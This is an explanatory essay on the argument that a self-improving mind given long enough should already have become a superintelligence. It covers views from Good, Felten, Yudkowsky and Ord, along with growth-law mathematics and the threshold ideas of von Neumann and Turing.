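# Why no superintelligence exists yet: the argument that a self-improving mind with unlimited time should already have become one

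## What the argument says and what it assumes

A superintelligence is a mind or system that far exceeds the best humans in practically all intellectual work. In a common account of how one might arise, a machine that is good at designing machines designs a better one, which then takes over the designing, and ability grows with each version until people are far behind. The "why not already" argument is that if each improvement helps with the next, anything that has been improving itself for long enough should be a superintelligence by now. Nobody has found or built one, so some assumption in the account must be false. People disagree about which assumption is false and whether it is also false for AI.

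### Good's claim

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the picture its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better ones, and there would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, and declined to guess what principles those later machines would use.

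The idea is a little older than the paper. Good described the same mechanism in 1959, as Muehlhauser notes in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), and Turing wrote in 1951 that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers".

Recursive self-improvement is the loop in Good's reasoning in which a system improves itself or its successor, and the improved version does the next round of improving. An ordinary series of upgrades lacks this feedback. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues write in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that machines that have made themselves smarter find further opportunities to do so. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement that speeds up until the system's abilities far exceed those of humans. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and people describe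 it by how long it takes, which might be anything from days to decades.

Fast economic growth is different from an intelligence explosion. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives the example of a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which software copies of scanned human brains do the work and the world economy doubles in months. The model includes no mind smarter than existing humans, so it is not a model of an intelligence explosion.

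Good's claim is about what would follow if a machine existed that beat every human at everything intellectual. No such machine has existed, so the lack of an intelligence explosion so far doesn't contradict him. The "why not already" argument bears on a broader belief, often held alongside Good's, that self-improvement compounds for capable systems in general, including those far short of superintelligence. Yudkowsky quotes a version of the key assumption from the philosopher David Chalmers, whose "proportionality thesis" holds that among systems of a certain class, an increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. History can test this thesis if the class includes humans or existing software, but not if it includes only machines above human level.

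### Six claims that cannot all be true

The argument is easiest to examine as a set of claims about a candidate, meaning anything that someone says has been improving itself for a long time.

1. The candidate can improve itself.
2. It has had practically unlimited time.
3. Its improvements keep coming and do not shrink away.
4. No other input runs out.
5. People would notice the result.
6. Nobody observes a superintelligence.

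Claims (1) to (4) together imply that the candidate is already a superintelligence. Adding claim (5) implies that people should have seen it, which contradicts claim (6). So at least one of the six claims is false. Logic alone does not determine which claims are false or how many, and the answer may be different for human science than for a computer program.

Candidates for such a self-improving mind come in three kinds. The human ones are persons, sciences, companies and civilisation as a whole. The online list *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* records the physicist David Deutsch's view that there is no reason to single out AI as an exceptional technology, since "we already have billions of humans". Software candidates are programs written to improve themselves. Cosmic candidates are alien civilisations that may have started long before ours. Each kind casts doubt on a different claim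 in the argument. People have clearly improved their tools, but it is less clear that they have improved themselves. Programs can rewrite their own code, but the oldest of them have had only decades to do so. An alien civilisation could have had billions of years and still be too far away for us to notice.

"Unlimited time" can mean three things. It can mean a very long time by the clock, such as ten thousand years of farming and cities. It can mean a long time relative to the generation time, which is how long one round of the improvement loop takes. A program that finishes a round every second completes 86,400 in a day, while a civilisation whose rounds last 25 years completes 400 in ten thousand years. It can also mean literally infinite time, which no known candidate has had.

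What claim (3) has to establish depends on whether "unlimited" time means infinite time or just a very long time. Suppose the first round of self-improvement adds one unit of ability and each later round adds half as much as the one before. The total never reaches 2, even with infinite time. Now suppose the rounds add 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. These gains also shrink, but their total has no upper limit. It passes 10 after 12,367 rounds and 20 after roughly 272 million. With infinite time this second candidate would reach any level, but after 400 rounds it gets to only about 6.6. So if time were infinite, it would be enough for the gains to add up without limit. For any real candidate, the gains must also add up fast enough to take it from where it started to superintelligence in the rounds it has had. Whether ten thousand years is long enough therefore depends on the number of rounds in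 that time and how much each one adds.

### Which claim to give up

The sceptic of an intelligence explosion rejects claim (3), holding that each improvement makes the next harder to find, or else that there is a ceiling. Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton University, uses chess as an example of a ceiling. Chess players measure skill by the Elo rating, which has a maximum because nobody can play better than perfectly. In *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Felten cites research by Ken Regan that puts perfect play at about 3600. Felten placed the best programs of the time between roughly 3400 and 3500. Computer chess had been gaining about 50 points a year, so on his estimate it had only a couple of years of growth left.

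Chess shows that steady improvement can reach a limit, but it is weaker evidence against superintelligence than it seems, because the programs were already far better than any human player when they neared that limit. A limit on the general ability to design minds would explain the absence of a superintelligence only if it were below the level of superintelligence, and chess gives no evidence of where that limit is.

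Defenders of the intelligence explosion reject other parts of the argument. Yudkowsky in effect denies claim (1) for human beings, at least in the strong sense that the argument needs. He says people have had compound returns from agriculture, science and computers, but could never reinvest them in bigger brains, faster neurons or better low-level algorithms for their neural circuits. Another reply rejects claim (3) for every candidate so far but keeps it for AI, on the ground that improvements keep producing further improvements only above some threshold of ability.

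Claim (4), that no other input runs out, is also an obvious target, but attacking it may help the other side. The writer Kevin Kelly argues that an intelligence without experiments, prototypes and failures "can have thoughts but not results", and that an achievement like immortality would take many generations of experiments on living organisms. A lack of experiments would partly explain why clever people with centuries to work in did not become superintelligent by thinking alone. But Kelly is talking about future AI, and he expects the same shortage to hold it back.

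A few people question the last two claims. Kelly suggests that people will one day realise the Singularity, the popular name for the upheaval that superintelligence would bring, has already happened. The science-fiction writer Terry Bisson writes in *The Singularity*, "The Singularity has already happened. We missed it." His evidence is that his mother's generation was born into a world of fire, horses and steam and died in one connected by electronics. That is a fair description of a technological upheaval, but it is not evidence of any mind that far exceeds the best humans, so it does not refute claim (6).

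### The step from the past to AI

Suppose the sceptic is right about claim (3), and every candidate so far did improve itself until its gains shrank away. To conclude anything about AI, the sceptic must also assume that AI resembles those candidates in whatever respect made their gains shrink.

Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a sceptical talk, opens with a story that shows how much can depend on a premise of this sort. In 1945, as American physicists prepared to test the atomic bomb, someone asked whether the explosion could start a self-sustaining reaction in the nitrogen of the atmosphere. The atmosphere had never burned, but the fireball would be hotter than any event in the Earth's history, so that record offered little reassurance, and a good answer had to come from the physics of nitrogen. The record would have been strong evidence if the explosion had been smaller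 and cooler.

Yudkowsky states the resemblance premise fairly, as part of a view he roughly attributes to Hanson. On this view, world economic growth has been more or less exponential for many decades, which is how a world full of smart agents behaves when they make discoveries and reinvest the proceeds, and there is no reason to expect a change "from carbon to silicon" to yield anything different. Yudkowsky replies with the point about brains again. An AI could reinvest in its own hardware, speed and algorithms, so its growth curve should rise much more sharply than the human one.

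Both sides can accept that an AI would have access to its own design in a way that human civilisation has not, but they disagree about whether this matters. The sceptic has to assume that such access would not have got people much further, perhaps because better designs are so hard to find that a smarter searcher gains little. The defender has to assume that the lack of it was a large part of what held people back. The absence of a superintelligence so far is consistent with either assumption. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody has a strong grasp of how hard it is to improve a general AI by adding resources or changing its algorithms. That seems right, and it means his reply gives a reason to doubt that AI would resemble human civilisation but does not show that AI would undergo an intelligence explosion.

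### Felten's demand

Felten came close to making the full argument in January 2018, in a series of CITP posts on why he doubted the Singularity. The first, *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, dealt with literally infinite growth, for which he knew of no theoretical basis. The second, on 4 January, argued that designing machines might bring the same diminishing returns as computer chess, in which case machine intelligence would grow only slightly faster than linearly. At the end of that post, he introduced his next topic, writing that Singularity theorists "have to explain, consistently with their other claims, why the Singularity hasn't happened already".

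Four days later he added a note saying that the next post would answer comments on the chess example and that the other challenge would have to wait. The third post covered chess ratings. In the fourth, CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*, he discussed AI systems that researchers grade by error rate, and promised a further instalment on how different AI tasks connect. Felten's list of posts on the blog shows nothing more on the Singularity, only later posts on blockchain, data breaches and a podcast. He also lectured on AI that winter. Yau (2018), in *Princeton's Prof. Edward Felten gave the 2018 Grafstein Lecture*, reports that he put the burden of proof on those who argue that an intelligence explosion is near. Chou (2018) describes the alternative he offered, a gradual "multiplicity" in which people and machines work together. Neither mentions the postponed argument, and Felten appears never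 to have published it.

The remaining argument is one sentence, but its phrase "consistently with their other claims" is a real constraint, because any explanation of why past candidates did not become superintelligent also implies something about future ones. Someone who says that humanity stalled because it could not modify its own design must expect more from systems that can modify theirs, and must explain why a program with full access to its own code might improve a little and stop. Someone who says that slow experiments held human science back must show why they would not hold AI back too. A defender who gives a different excuse for each candidate and then exempts AI from all of them has explained very little.

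But both sides have a burden of proof. Felten can reasonably ask anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion to explain why no superintelligence exists yet. Anyone who uses that absence to predict that there will be no explosion must supply the resemblance premise, which Felten did not do.

### Impossible, slow, or late

Two other sceptical positions are easy to confuse with this one. The first is that superintelligence, or even human-level machine intelligence, is impossible. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* lists such objections under separate headings. They include the philosopher J. R. Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem that no machine can be an adequate model of the mind, and Hawkins's point that there are always limits to how big and fast computers can run. These arguments rest on the nature of minds or machines, so any force they have would remain even if nobody had ever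 tried to improve anything. The "why not already" argument rests on the fact that no superintelligence has appeared. The same list includes a short example from a contributor named Rodgers, who compares the Singularity to extraterrestrial life: "if it were there, we would have seen it by now". The only reply given is "Not true", which does not identify which of the six claims to reject.

Even if the "why not already" argument is entirely correct, superintelligence could still be possible. If self-improvement never compounds, people might build a superintelligence by ordinary engineering, with each step taking at least as much effort as the last.

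The second position is that AI progress is slow. In *The Singularity Is Far*, Scott Aaronson allows that people may have built superintelligent AIs a century from now, but thinks this is less likely than enthusiasts suppose. Someone who holds this view can explain why no superintelligence exists yet without finding a flaw in the idea of self-improvement. They can reject claim (2), because a slow process may not have had enough time.

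Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*). The novelist Vernor Vinge, who gave the Singularity its name, said in 1993 that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, and Vinge (2010) kept to those dates. Good's date has passed, while Vinge's range has not yet ended. Good's missed date is evidence that he underestimated how hard the first such machine would be to build, but it is not evidence about what the machine would do once it existed.

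## How long self-improvement takes under different laws of growth

Claim (3) in the argument is that a candidate's improvements keep coming and do not shrink away. Whether they would have produced a superintelligence by now depends on how strongly present ability speeds up further improvement. Economists usually write this relationship as a single equation, which is also the starting point of Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*:

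dA/dt = kA^r

A is the candidate's capability and dA/dt is the rate at which it rises. The constant k sets the initial pace, and the power r is the returns exponent. If r is 0, a more capable system improves itself no faster than a less capable one. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the rate of improvement, and if r is 2, doubling A quadruples it.

### A thousandfold gain from the same starting rate

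Four hypothetical candidates all start at A = 1 and at first improve by 0.01% a year, so k = 0.0001. They differ only in r. The number of years since the start is t.

| r | A after t years | Years to double | Years to grow tenfold | Years to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + kt | 10,000 | 90,000 | 9.99 million |
| 1/2 | (1 + kt/2)² | 8,284 | 43,246 | 612,000 |
| 1 | e^(kt) | 6,931 | 23,026 | 69,000 |
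| 2 | 1/(1 − kt) | 5,000 | 9,000 | 9,990 |

After 5,000 years the four candidates have reached about 1.5, 1.56, 1.65 and 2 times their starting ability. An observer with only a rough measure of ability would struggle to tell which law each was following. Yet by the time the fourth has improved a thousandfold, none of the others has tripled.

Growth with r above 1 is called hyperbolic, and its formula reaches infinity at a finite date. For r = 2, that date is year 10,000. The first doubling takes 5,000 years. By year 9,000, the candidate has grown tenfold and is improving by 0.1% a year. The next hundredfold gain takes 990 years, whereas it would take about 4,600 if the rate stayed at 0.1%.

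This is the mathematics behind the reply that self-improvement is slow until shortly before the end. The reply is consistent and explains why nothing has happened yet, as Felten demanded. But it gives no reason to believe that r is 2, because the first few thousand years look much the same when r is 0.

The starting rate matters as much as r. A candidate that starts at 1% a year instead of 0.01% takes a hundredth of the time in every row. That is about 690 years for r = 1 and just under 100 years for r = 2.

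### Growth without limit can still be too slow

Under this equation, A grows without limit for any r, even a negative one. If r is −1, so that doubling A halves the rate of improvement, the same candidate still gains a thousandfold, but this takes 5 billion years, longer than the Earth has existed. Ord points out that this endless growth is a by-product of the formula. Standard growth models describe diminishing returns in a way that never stops growth, while more flexible equations can easily level off.

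A sceptic who believes self-improvement has a ceiling needs a law of growth that implies one. For example, if the first round adds 1 and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never reaches 2, even in unlimited time. Shrinking gains don't always imply a ceiling, since gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on eventually add up to more than any given level.

In a finite time, a candidate whose growth has a ceiling can improve more than one whose growth has none. Suppose a candidate's first gain is 1 and each later gain is a fixed fraction q of the one before. Its total gain approaches 1/(1 − q), which is 1,000 when q is 0.999. With that q, it passes 10 in its eleventh round and 900 in its 2,302nd. A candidate with gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on has no ceiling, but it needs about 10^434 rounds to reach 1,000. Over a few hundred or a few thousand rounds, how quickly a candidate's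 gains shrink matters much more than whether its growth has a limit.

*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives an everyday example of self-improvement that dies out. A company that spends $10 million a year making widgets pays $5 million for research that makes the process 3% more efficient. This saves $300,000 a year, so the company needs more than 16 years to recover the cost, and the savings cannot pay for ever larger rounds of research. The essay adds that no recursive process in billions of years has run completely out of control, since the Earth still exists in its current form.

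That is the "why not already" argument at its largest scale. It is good evidence that feedback loops on Earth meet limits, but few people deny that AI would meet them too. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. The usual claim is that a hyperbola fits part of the curve, until a limit slows growth. A loop that levelled off after a thousandfold gain would be consistent with both that claim and the planet's survival.

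### Felten's logarithm and the chess ratings

Felten's comparison of machine design with chess amounts to a law with weaker returns than any positive r. In his second CITP post, he assumed that intelligence improves at a rate proportional to its logarithm, so over a long time T it grows like T log T.

The worked example needs a slightly adjusted form of this law, because the logarithm of 1 is 0 and a candidate at A = 1 would never improve. With a rate of k(1 + log A), using natural logarithms, a thousandfold gain takes about 1.5 million years. A candidate with a thousand times its original ability improves only about eight times as fast as it did at the start, compared with 32 times as fast when r = 1/2.

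Felten's evidence was a graph of computer chess ratings since the 1980s. The ratings had risen in a nearly straight line, even though computing capacity had grown exponentially and chess algorithms had improved in a similar way. Readers objected that the straight line came from the scale. Chess's Elo system predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings, so a player rated 100 points higher should get 64% of the possible score, whether both players are beginners or champions. In the third CITP post, Felten described a scale called ExpElo, which replaces each rating with its exponential and compares players by ratio. ExpElo makes the same predictions as Elo, but computer chess has improved exponentially when measured on it.

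Felten accepted that the two scales are equally valid mathematically, but defended Elo as the natural one because chess officials had adopted it long before anyone used it to argue about AI, and because the U.S. Chess Federation's skill classes each span 200 points. Ord, who does not mention Felten, starts from the other scale. He treats Elo as the logarithm of a more fundamental quantity, a player's strength in the Bradley-Terry model, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. He thinks it is unclear whether "exponential" or "linear" better describes progress in chess AI.

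On the usual Elo formula, the gain of about 50 points a year that Felten reports means strength rose by about a third each year. Computing power was growing by about 60% a year, so strength grew as roughly the 0.6 power of computing power, or the 0.3 power if better algorithms contributed as much as computing power did. If machine design gave similar returns, r would be between 0.3 and 0.6, close to the second row of the table. Felten's T log T formula would then be wrong, but his main conclusion would still hold because growth would be slower than exponential.

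Chess is weak evidence about machine design on either scale. Felten acknowledged that nobody can know for sure whether chess and machine design are alike. He believed they are, based on his knowledge of complexity theory, the study of how much more computers can achieve with more resources.

The choice of scale also changes the shape of growth curves outside chess. In his fourth post, in Freedom to Tinker (2018), Felten drew a different curve for the value that AI creates on a task, which is close to a single step at the moment when AI passes human performance. A more recent essay, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, compares two popular measures of current AI. An index of capabilities gives a shallow straight line, while the length of task that a model can complete, as measured by the research group METR, gives an exponential or steeper curve. According to the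 essay, if task length were proportional to capability, the step from Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than everything before Opus 4.5.

It helps the "why not already" argument that dates do not depend on the scale used to measure ability. A machine passes the best humans on the same day whether we plot its ability or the logarithm of its ability. Ord proves that if a curve A reaches infinity by some date, then log A does too. Faster-than-exponential growth does depend on the scale, since A can grow faster than exponentially while log A does not.

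A formula in which a measure of performance reaches infinity implies a superintelligence only if that measure covers practically all intellectual work. For example, engineers might measure a system by the average time between its mistakes. If the system stops making mistakes, that measure becomes infinite, but its success rate only rises to 100%.

### When machines do the research

One theoretical basis for the literal singularity that Felten doubted in his first CITP post comes from a model in which ideas get steadily harder to find. The economist Charles Jones published it in 1995, and Ord sets it out as follows:

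dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology.
- L is the number of researchers.
- δ is the productivity of each researcher.
- λ is at most 1 and measures how much researchers get in each other's way. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, they duplicate some of one another's work.
- β is above 0 and measures how much harder new ideas become to find as people use up the easy ones.

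If the number of researchers is fixed, the power on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so technology grows more slowly than exponentially. Jones explained the exponential growth of real-world technology by the exponential growth of the population.

Now suppose that AI systems do the research. Let A be their efficiency, meaning how much research labour a given amount of computing power provides, and let C be the amount of computing power. The labour supply is then C times A. Putting CA in place of L gives:

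dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, this is the equation from the start of the section, with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is hyperbolic whenever λ is greater than β.

Switching from a fixed number of human researchers to AI researchers can greatly shorten the time needed, even though research is no easier. If λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, a candidate that starts by improving 0.01% a year needs 612,000 years for a thousandfold gain with human researchers (r = 0.5), but about 33,000 years with AI researchers (r = 1.25). A defender can therefore explain the past and predict a faster future with the same values of λ and β, which meets Felten's requirement that they do so "consistently with their other claims". Whether λ is greater than β in AI research is an empirical question.

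The derivation is limited in two ways. It assumes that AI provides all the labour, and, as Ord stresses, A in this model is efficiency, so the quantity of research labour explodes. A thousandfold rise means a thousand times as much work from researchers who are no cleverer than before. Ord regards the model as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

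Solomonoff (1985) made this argument about computer hardware, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, long before economists took it up. The cost of computing was then halving about every four years, and he supposed that the pace depended on the number of computer scientists, human and artificial. Once artificial scientists had doubled the size of the community, the cost would halve every two years. That would make more artificial scientists affordable, and they would speed up the halving again. In Ord's simplified version, computing speed first doubles in two years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The doublings take 2, 1, 1/2 years and so on, so infinitely many fit into four years.

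Solomonoff's own model has two equations. In one, the size of the research community grows in proportion to spending on machines and to how much computing a dollar buys. In the other, the percentage growth of computing per dollar is proportional to the size of the community. Together they make the community's growth rate roughly proportional to the square of its size, which is the r = 2 law. If a year's spending at the initial price would buy a whole community's worth of machines, the community's size reaches infinity after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.51 years, less than five times as long as with the full budget.

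He did not take the infinity literally. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped applying, and he concluded only that the community would probably grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years. This growth would also not start until machines equal to the whole community became affordable, which he estimated would happen about forty years after he wrote. Until then, human work keeps halving costs every four years, so an observer would see ordinary exponential growth and no superintelligence.

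In an afterthought, Solomonoff suggested that returns might be even stronger. Scientists share ideas slowly, by talking, while the parts of one large machine could share them in full detail. He therefore expected a machine with n times the capacity to do much more than n times as much science. In Jones's terms, λ would be above 1, which Jones rules out.

### Rounds that take time

These equations all treat feedback as continuous, so that each small gain immediately speeds up the next. In practice, somebody has to design, build and test an improved system before it can make further improvements. Ord's main contribution is to work out what follows if each round of improvement takes time.

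He first replaces the continuous equation with one that counts rounds. If A_n is the capability after n rounds and each round adds an amount f(A_n) that depends on the capability so far, then

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

Suppose that capability A starts at 1 and each round adds A². Capability goes 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, and exceeds ten trillion after the sixth round. The corresponding continuous curve reaches infinity in the time of a single round. The stepwise version never does, because only finitely many rounds fit in before any date and each adds a finite amount. So if rounds have a fixed length, or get shorter but never shorter than some minimum, the curve has no vertical asymptote, meaning a date by which it rises above every level.

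To reach infinity by a finite date, a candidate needs infinitely many rounds before that date. Its generation time, the length of one round, must therefore shrink towards zero fast enough that the lengths add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition. Rounds that last 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 years and so on meet it, since all of them are over within a year. If the rounds last 1, 1/2, 1/3 years and so on, they also shrink towards zero, but their total length has no limit, so only finitely many are over by any given date. Ord's boundlessness condition is that the gains add up to more than any finite amount.

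His theorem states that capability has a vertical asymptote exactly when both conditions hold. If the Zeno condition fails, the candidate completes only finitely many rounds by any date. If boundlessness fails, it stays below a ceiling even after infinitely many rounds. If both hold, it completes infinitely many rounds by a finite date and passes every level of capability before then.

Meeting one condition by a wide margin cannot make up for failing the other. Ord imagines a candidate that multiplies its capability by 2^A in every round, with rounds that last 1, 1/2, 1/3 years and so on. It grows extremely fast but has no asymptote. In a second case, the nth round adds only 1/n to capability but lasts 1/n^1.01 years, so the rounds shorten very slightly faster than in the first case. Starting from nothing, this candidate reaches infinity after about 100.6 years. It passes 10 in the tenth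 year, 100 in the 64th, and 1,000 less than two days before the end. When it passes 1,000, it has completed some 10^434 rounds, more than any physical process could fit into a century.

Ord therefore thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. Each cycle of the loops that might improve AI takes decades if it involves developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips, months if it involves finding a better way to train a model, and seconds if it only changes the software around the model. The fastest loops affect only a small part of what makes a system capable, so they would soon stop producing gains if nothing else changed.

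Ord's argument removes the asymptote, but growth can still be fast. The sequence that passed ten trillion in six rounds had no asymptote either. The argument also changes little for a candidate with a slow start. If the r = 2 candidate in the table works in rounds of 25 years, it takes 10,150 years to grow a thousandfold instead of 9,990.

The formula kA^r leaves out laws under which growth is faster than exponential but has no asymptote, so that it never reaches infinity at a finite date. The simplest example is a rate proportional to A log A. Ord suggests that this could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their number, perhaps because they learn a little from one another's work. Ord acknowledges that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had earlier defended the same form, partly because it avoids infinite knowledge in a finite world.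 With the rate set at kA(1 + log A), the candidate in the example gains a thousandfold in about 20,700 years, less than a third of the time exponential growth takes.

Growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in finite time. Only a narrow range of continuous equations behave this way, but it is the normal case for faster-than-exponential growth when each round of improvement takes some minimum time. For example, if the growth rate keeps rising in equal steps, from 10% a month to 20% and then 30%, the curve has no vertical asymptote, even though its start can look like a hyperbola.

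Ord finds a path with four phases quite plausible. Human researchers first produce steady exponential growth. AI then takes over more of the work, rounds of improvement get shorter, and the growth rate climbs. When rounds cannot get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, and finally it levels off. People in the first phase would see no superintelligence and could not tell from their growth figures how high the later phases would go.

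### Which laws the absence counts against

We can use the absence of a superintelligence as a test by calculating how fast a candidate mind must improve at the start to gain a thousandfold in 10,000 years.

| Law of growth | Starting rate needed, per year |
|---|---|
| r = 0 | 10% |
| Felten's logarithm | 1.5% |
| r = 1/2 | 0.61% |
| r = 1 | 0.069% |
| A log A | 0.021% |
| r = 2 | 0.01% |

If a candidate started improving faster than the rate in a given row, had the full 10,000 years and ran short of nothing else, its failure to become a thousand times more capable is evidence against that row's law. Failure from a starting rate of 1% a year is evidence against any r above about 0.4, and failure from 0.1% a year is evidence against any r above about 0.9. Failure from 0.01% a year is evidence only against values of about 2 and higher, and is easily consistent with ordinary exponential growth.

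The starting rate of improvement needed to test each law is inversely proportional to the time available. A program that has been improving itself for 50 years tests r = 1 only if it began by improving at least about 14% a year, and r = 2 only if it began at about 2% or more. With a billion years, a starting rate of 0.0001% a year would be enough to test even r = 0.

A thousandfold gain is an arbitrary target, since nobody knows what multiple of present ability would make a superintelligence. The choice hardly matters for hyperbolic growth, because in the r = 2 example a millionfold gain comes only ten years after a thousandfold one. For r = 0, however, a millionfold gain takes a thousand times as long as a thousandfold one. The absence of a superintelligence therefore counts most against strongly hyperbolic growth from a known starting rate, and counts little against slow laws, under which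 nobody should expect one yet.

This result is consistent with both the sceptics' and the defenders' positions. Growth that levels off at a low ceiling would explain the absence of superintelligence however much time has passed, and so would any growth law with a slow enough start. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that the hypothesis of rapid self-improvement rests on growth assumptions without enough support. The calculations here partly support him, because a defender can use them to show that r = 2 is compatible with a long past without superintelligence, but needs other evidence to show that r is above 1.

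The sceptic has a similar difficulty predicting future growth. Ord argues that without strong assumptions about the form of the law, no finite stretch of growth can confirm an asymptote or rule one out, because weak returns over one range of ability can be followed by stronger returns over another. He would still count measured returns as limited evidence. In Jones's model, for example, r rises from 1 − β to 1 + λ − β when AI takes over the research. A long record of human research with r below 1 is therefore evidence against an explosion driven by a fixed number of human researchers, but it doesn't show whether λ is greater than β.

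## Whether a mind must start above some level to improve itself

Under the law dA/dt = kA^r, a candidate can improve from any starting level. But self-improvement may require a minimum level of ability. A candidate below that minimum would not improve even with unlimited time, so claim (1), that the candidate can improve itself, would be false for it. Its failure would then be little evidence about a candidate that starts higher.

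### Machines that build machines

The mathematician John von Neumann described a minimum of this sort in lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949. He was trying to reconcile two facts. Living organisms produce organisms as complicated as themselves and, over evolutionary time, more complicated ones, but machine tools seem to produce things less complicated than themselves. A machine that builds another needs a complete description of it, plus instructions for doing the work, so it ought to be more complicated than its product, and a line of such machines should get simpler with each generation.

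Von Neumann used "complication" to mean how much a thing can do, regardless of its structure. He proposed that machines below a critical size make things simpler than themselves. Machines above that size can make others that are equally or more complicated, and the process can become, in his word, "explosive". He guessed that the critical size was in the millions of parts, if the parts were simple and came in one or two dozen kinds, but he admitted he had no good estimate.

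He also showed how a machine can avoid the decline. Machine A builds whatever a coded description specifies, and machine B copies descriptions. Machine C makes B copy the description, makes A build the machine described, and attaches the copy to the result. None of these machines can reproduce alone, but together, given a description of A + B + C, they build another A + B + C with its own description attached. If the description also includes another machine, D, the offspring will carry D too. A random change to the description of D passes to later generations, whereas a change to the description of A, B or C usually makes the offspring sterile.

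B copies the description without interpreting it, so this machine can reproduce, and even evolve, without understanding its own design. According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university lecture notes, von Neumann regarded copying alone as trivial, since crystals can do it without growing in complexity. He wanted to find the minimum complexity needed for evolution by natural selection. A later paper, *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems*, proves that a similar threshold exists. In its theory, every entity has a "generation rank", which in most cases falls irreversibly from parent to descendant. Descendants avoid this decline if and only if the parent's rank meets the threshold.

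This makes it plausible that self-improvement has a threshold, but crossing von Neumann's threshold guarantees little further improvement. Von Neumann left open whether machines can build ever more efficient machines, because he had no clear definition of efficiency. Bacteria have been above the threshold for more than three billion years, and most of their descendants are still bacteria.

### Chains of ideas

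Turing (1950) suggested a threshold for minds while discussing Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can only do what people tell it. An idea put into such a machine would get some response and then die away, like the sound of a struck piano string. Turing also compared minds to an atomic pile, an early kind of nuclear reactor. A neutron that enters a small pile causes a disturbance that fades, but in a large enough pile the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile.

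Turing thought that most human minds were "subcritical", meaning that an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. A "smallish proportion" were supercritical and might turn one idea into a whole theory. Animal minds seemed to him definitely subcritical. He asked whether a machine could be supercritical, but he described the comparison as a recitation "tending to produce belief", not as a convincing argument.

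A mind's multiplication factor is the average number of further ideas that each of its ideas leads to. If the factor is 0.9, one idea leads on average to no more than 10 ideas in total, including itself, even if the mind thinks forever. If it is 1.1, the hundredth generation alone contains about 13,800 ideas on average, and the total grows without limit.

These figures are averages, and chance affects how long any single chain lasts. Suppose the number of new ideas that each idea yields varies randomly, following the Poisson distribution that statisticians use for counts of independent events. If the average is 1.1, a chain that starts from one idea still dies out about 82% of the time. Most such chains would therefore die out even in a supercritical mind, so a few failures would not show that a mind was subcritical.

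The length of each generation matters too. Yudkowsky describes the first man-made pile to sustain a nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi ran in Chicago in December 1942. Its multiplication factor was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. About 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of short-lived fission products. Without them the factor would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out, so the reaction could grow only as fast as the late neutrons arrived. If the neutrons released immediately had given a factor of 1.0006 on their own, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky adds that uranium atoms are not intelligent and that he doesn't mean this as an argument by analogy.

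He also describes an "intelligence fizzle", in which an AI's gain is only the logarithm of the work it invests. If it invests 1,000 units of work, it gains 6.908 (using natural logarithms). If it then invests the original 1,000 units plus that gain, it gains 6.915, and further rounds hardly change the figure.

A growth law needs some kind of loss to produce a threshold. People forget skills, for example, and knowledge disappears when the people who have it die. Suppose that r = 2 but the candidate also loses a fixed proportion c of its ability each year:

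dA/dt = kA² − cA

If k = 0.0001 and c = 0.0002, gains and losses balance at an ability of A = 2. A candidate that starts at 2.1 improves by 0.001% in the first year. It takes about 12,000 years to double its ability, which then becomes infinite in another 3,200. A candidate that starts at 1.9 loses 0.001% in the first year, and has lost half its ability by the time the other's becomes infinite. Both follow the same law, so the weaker candidate's failure is not evidence against r = 2.

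The dialogue *Surprised by Brains* applies this point to the past. Its sceptic sees no reason to think that life as we know it will end just because hominids have learned to signal with their vocal cords. Animal brains, he says, have existed for hundreds of millions of years without causing any such change. The believer answers that this lack of precedent among animal brains is the point, and that the first replicator was an earlier break of the same kind. The dialogue relies on hindsight, though, since many other new traits in the history of life must have changed very little.

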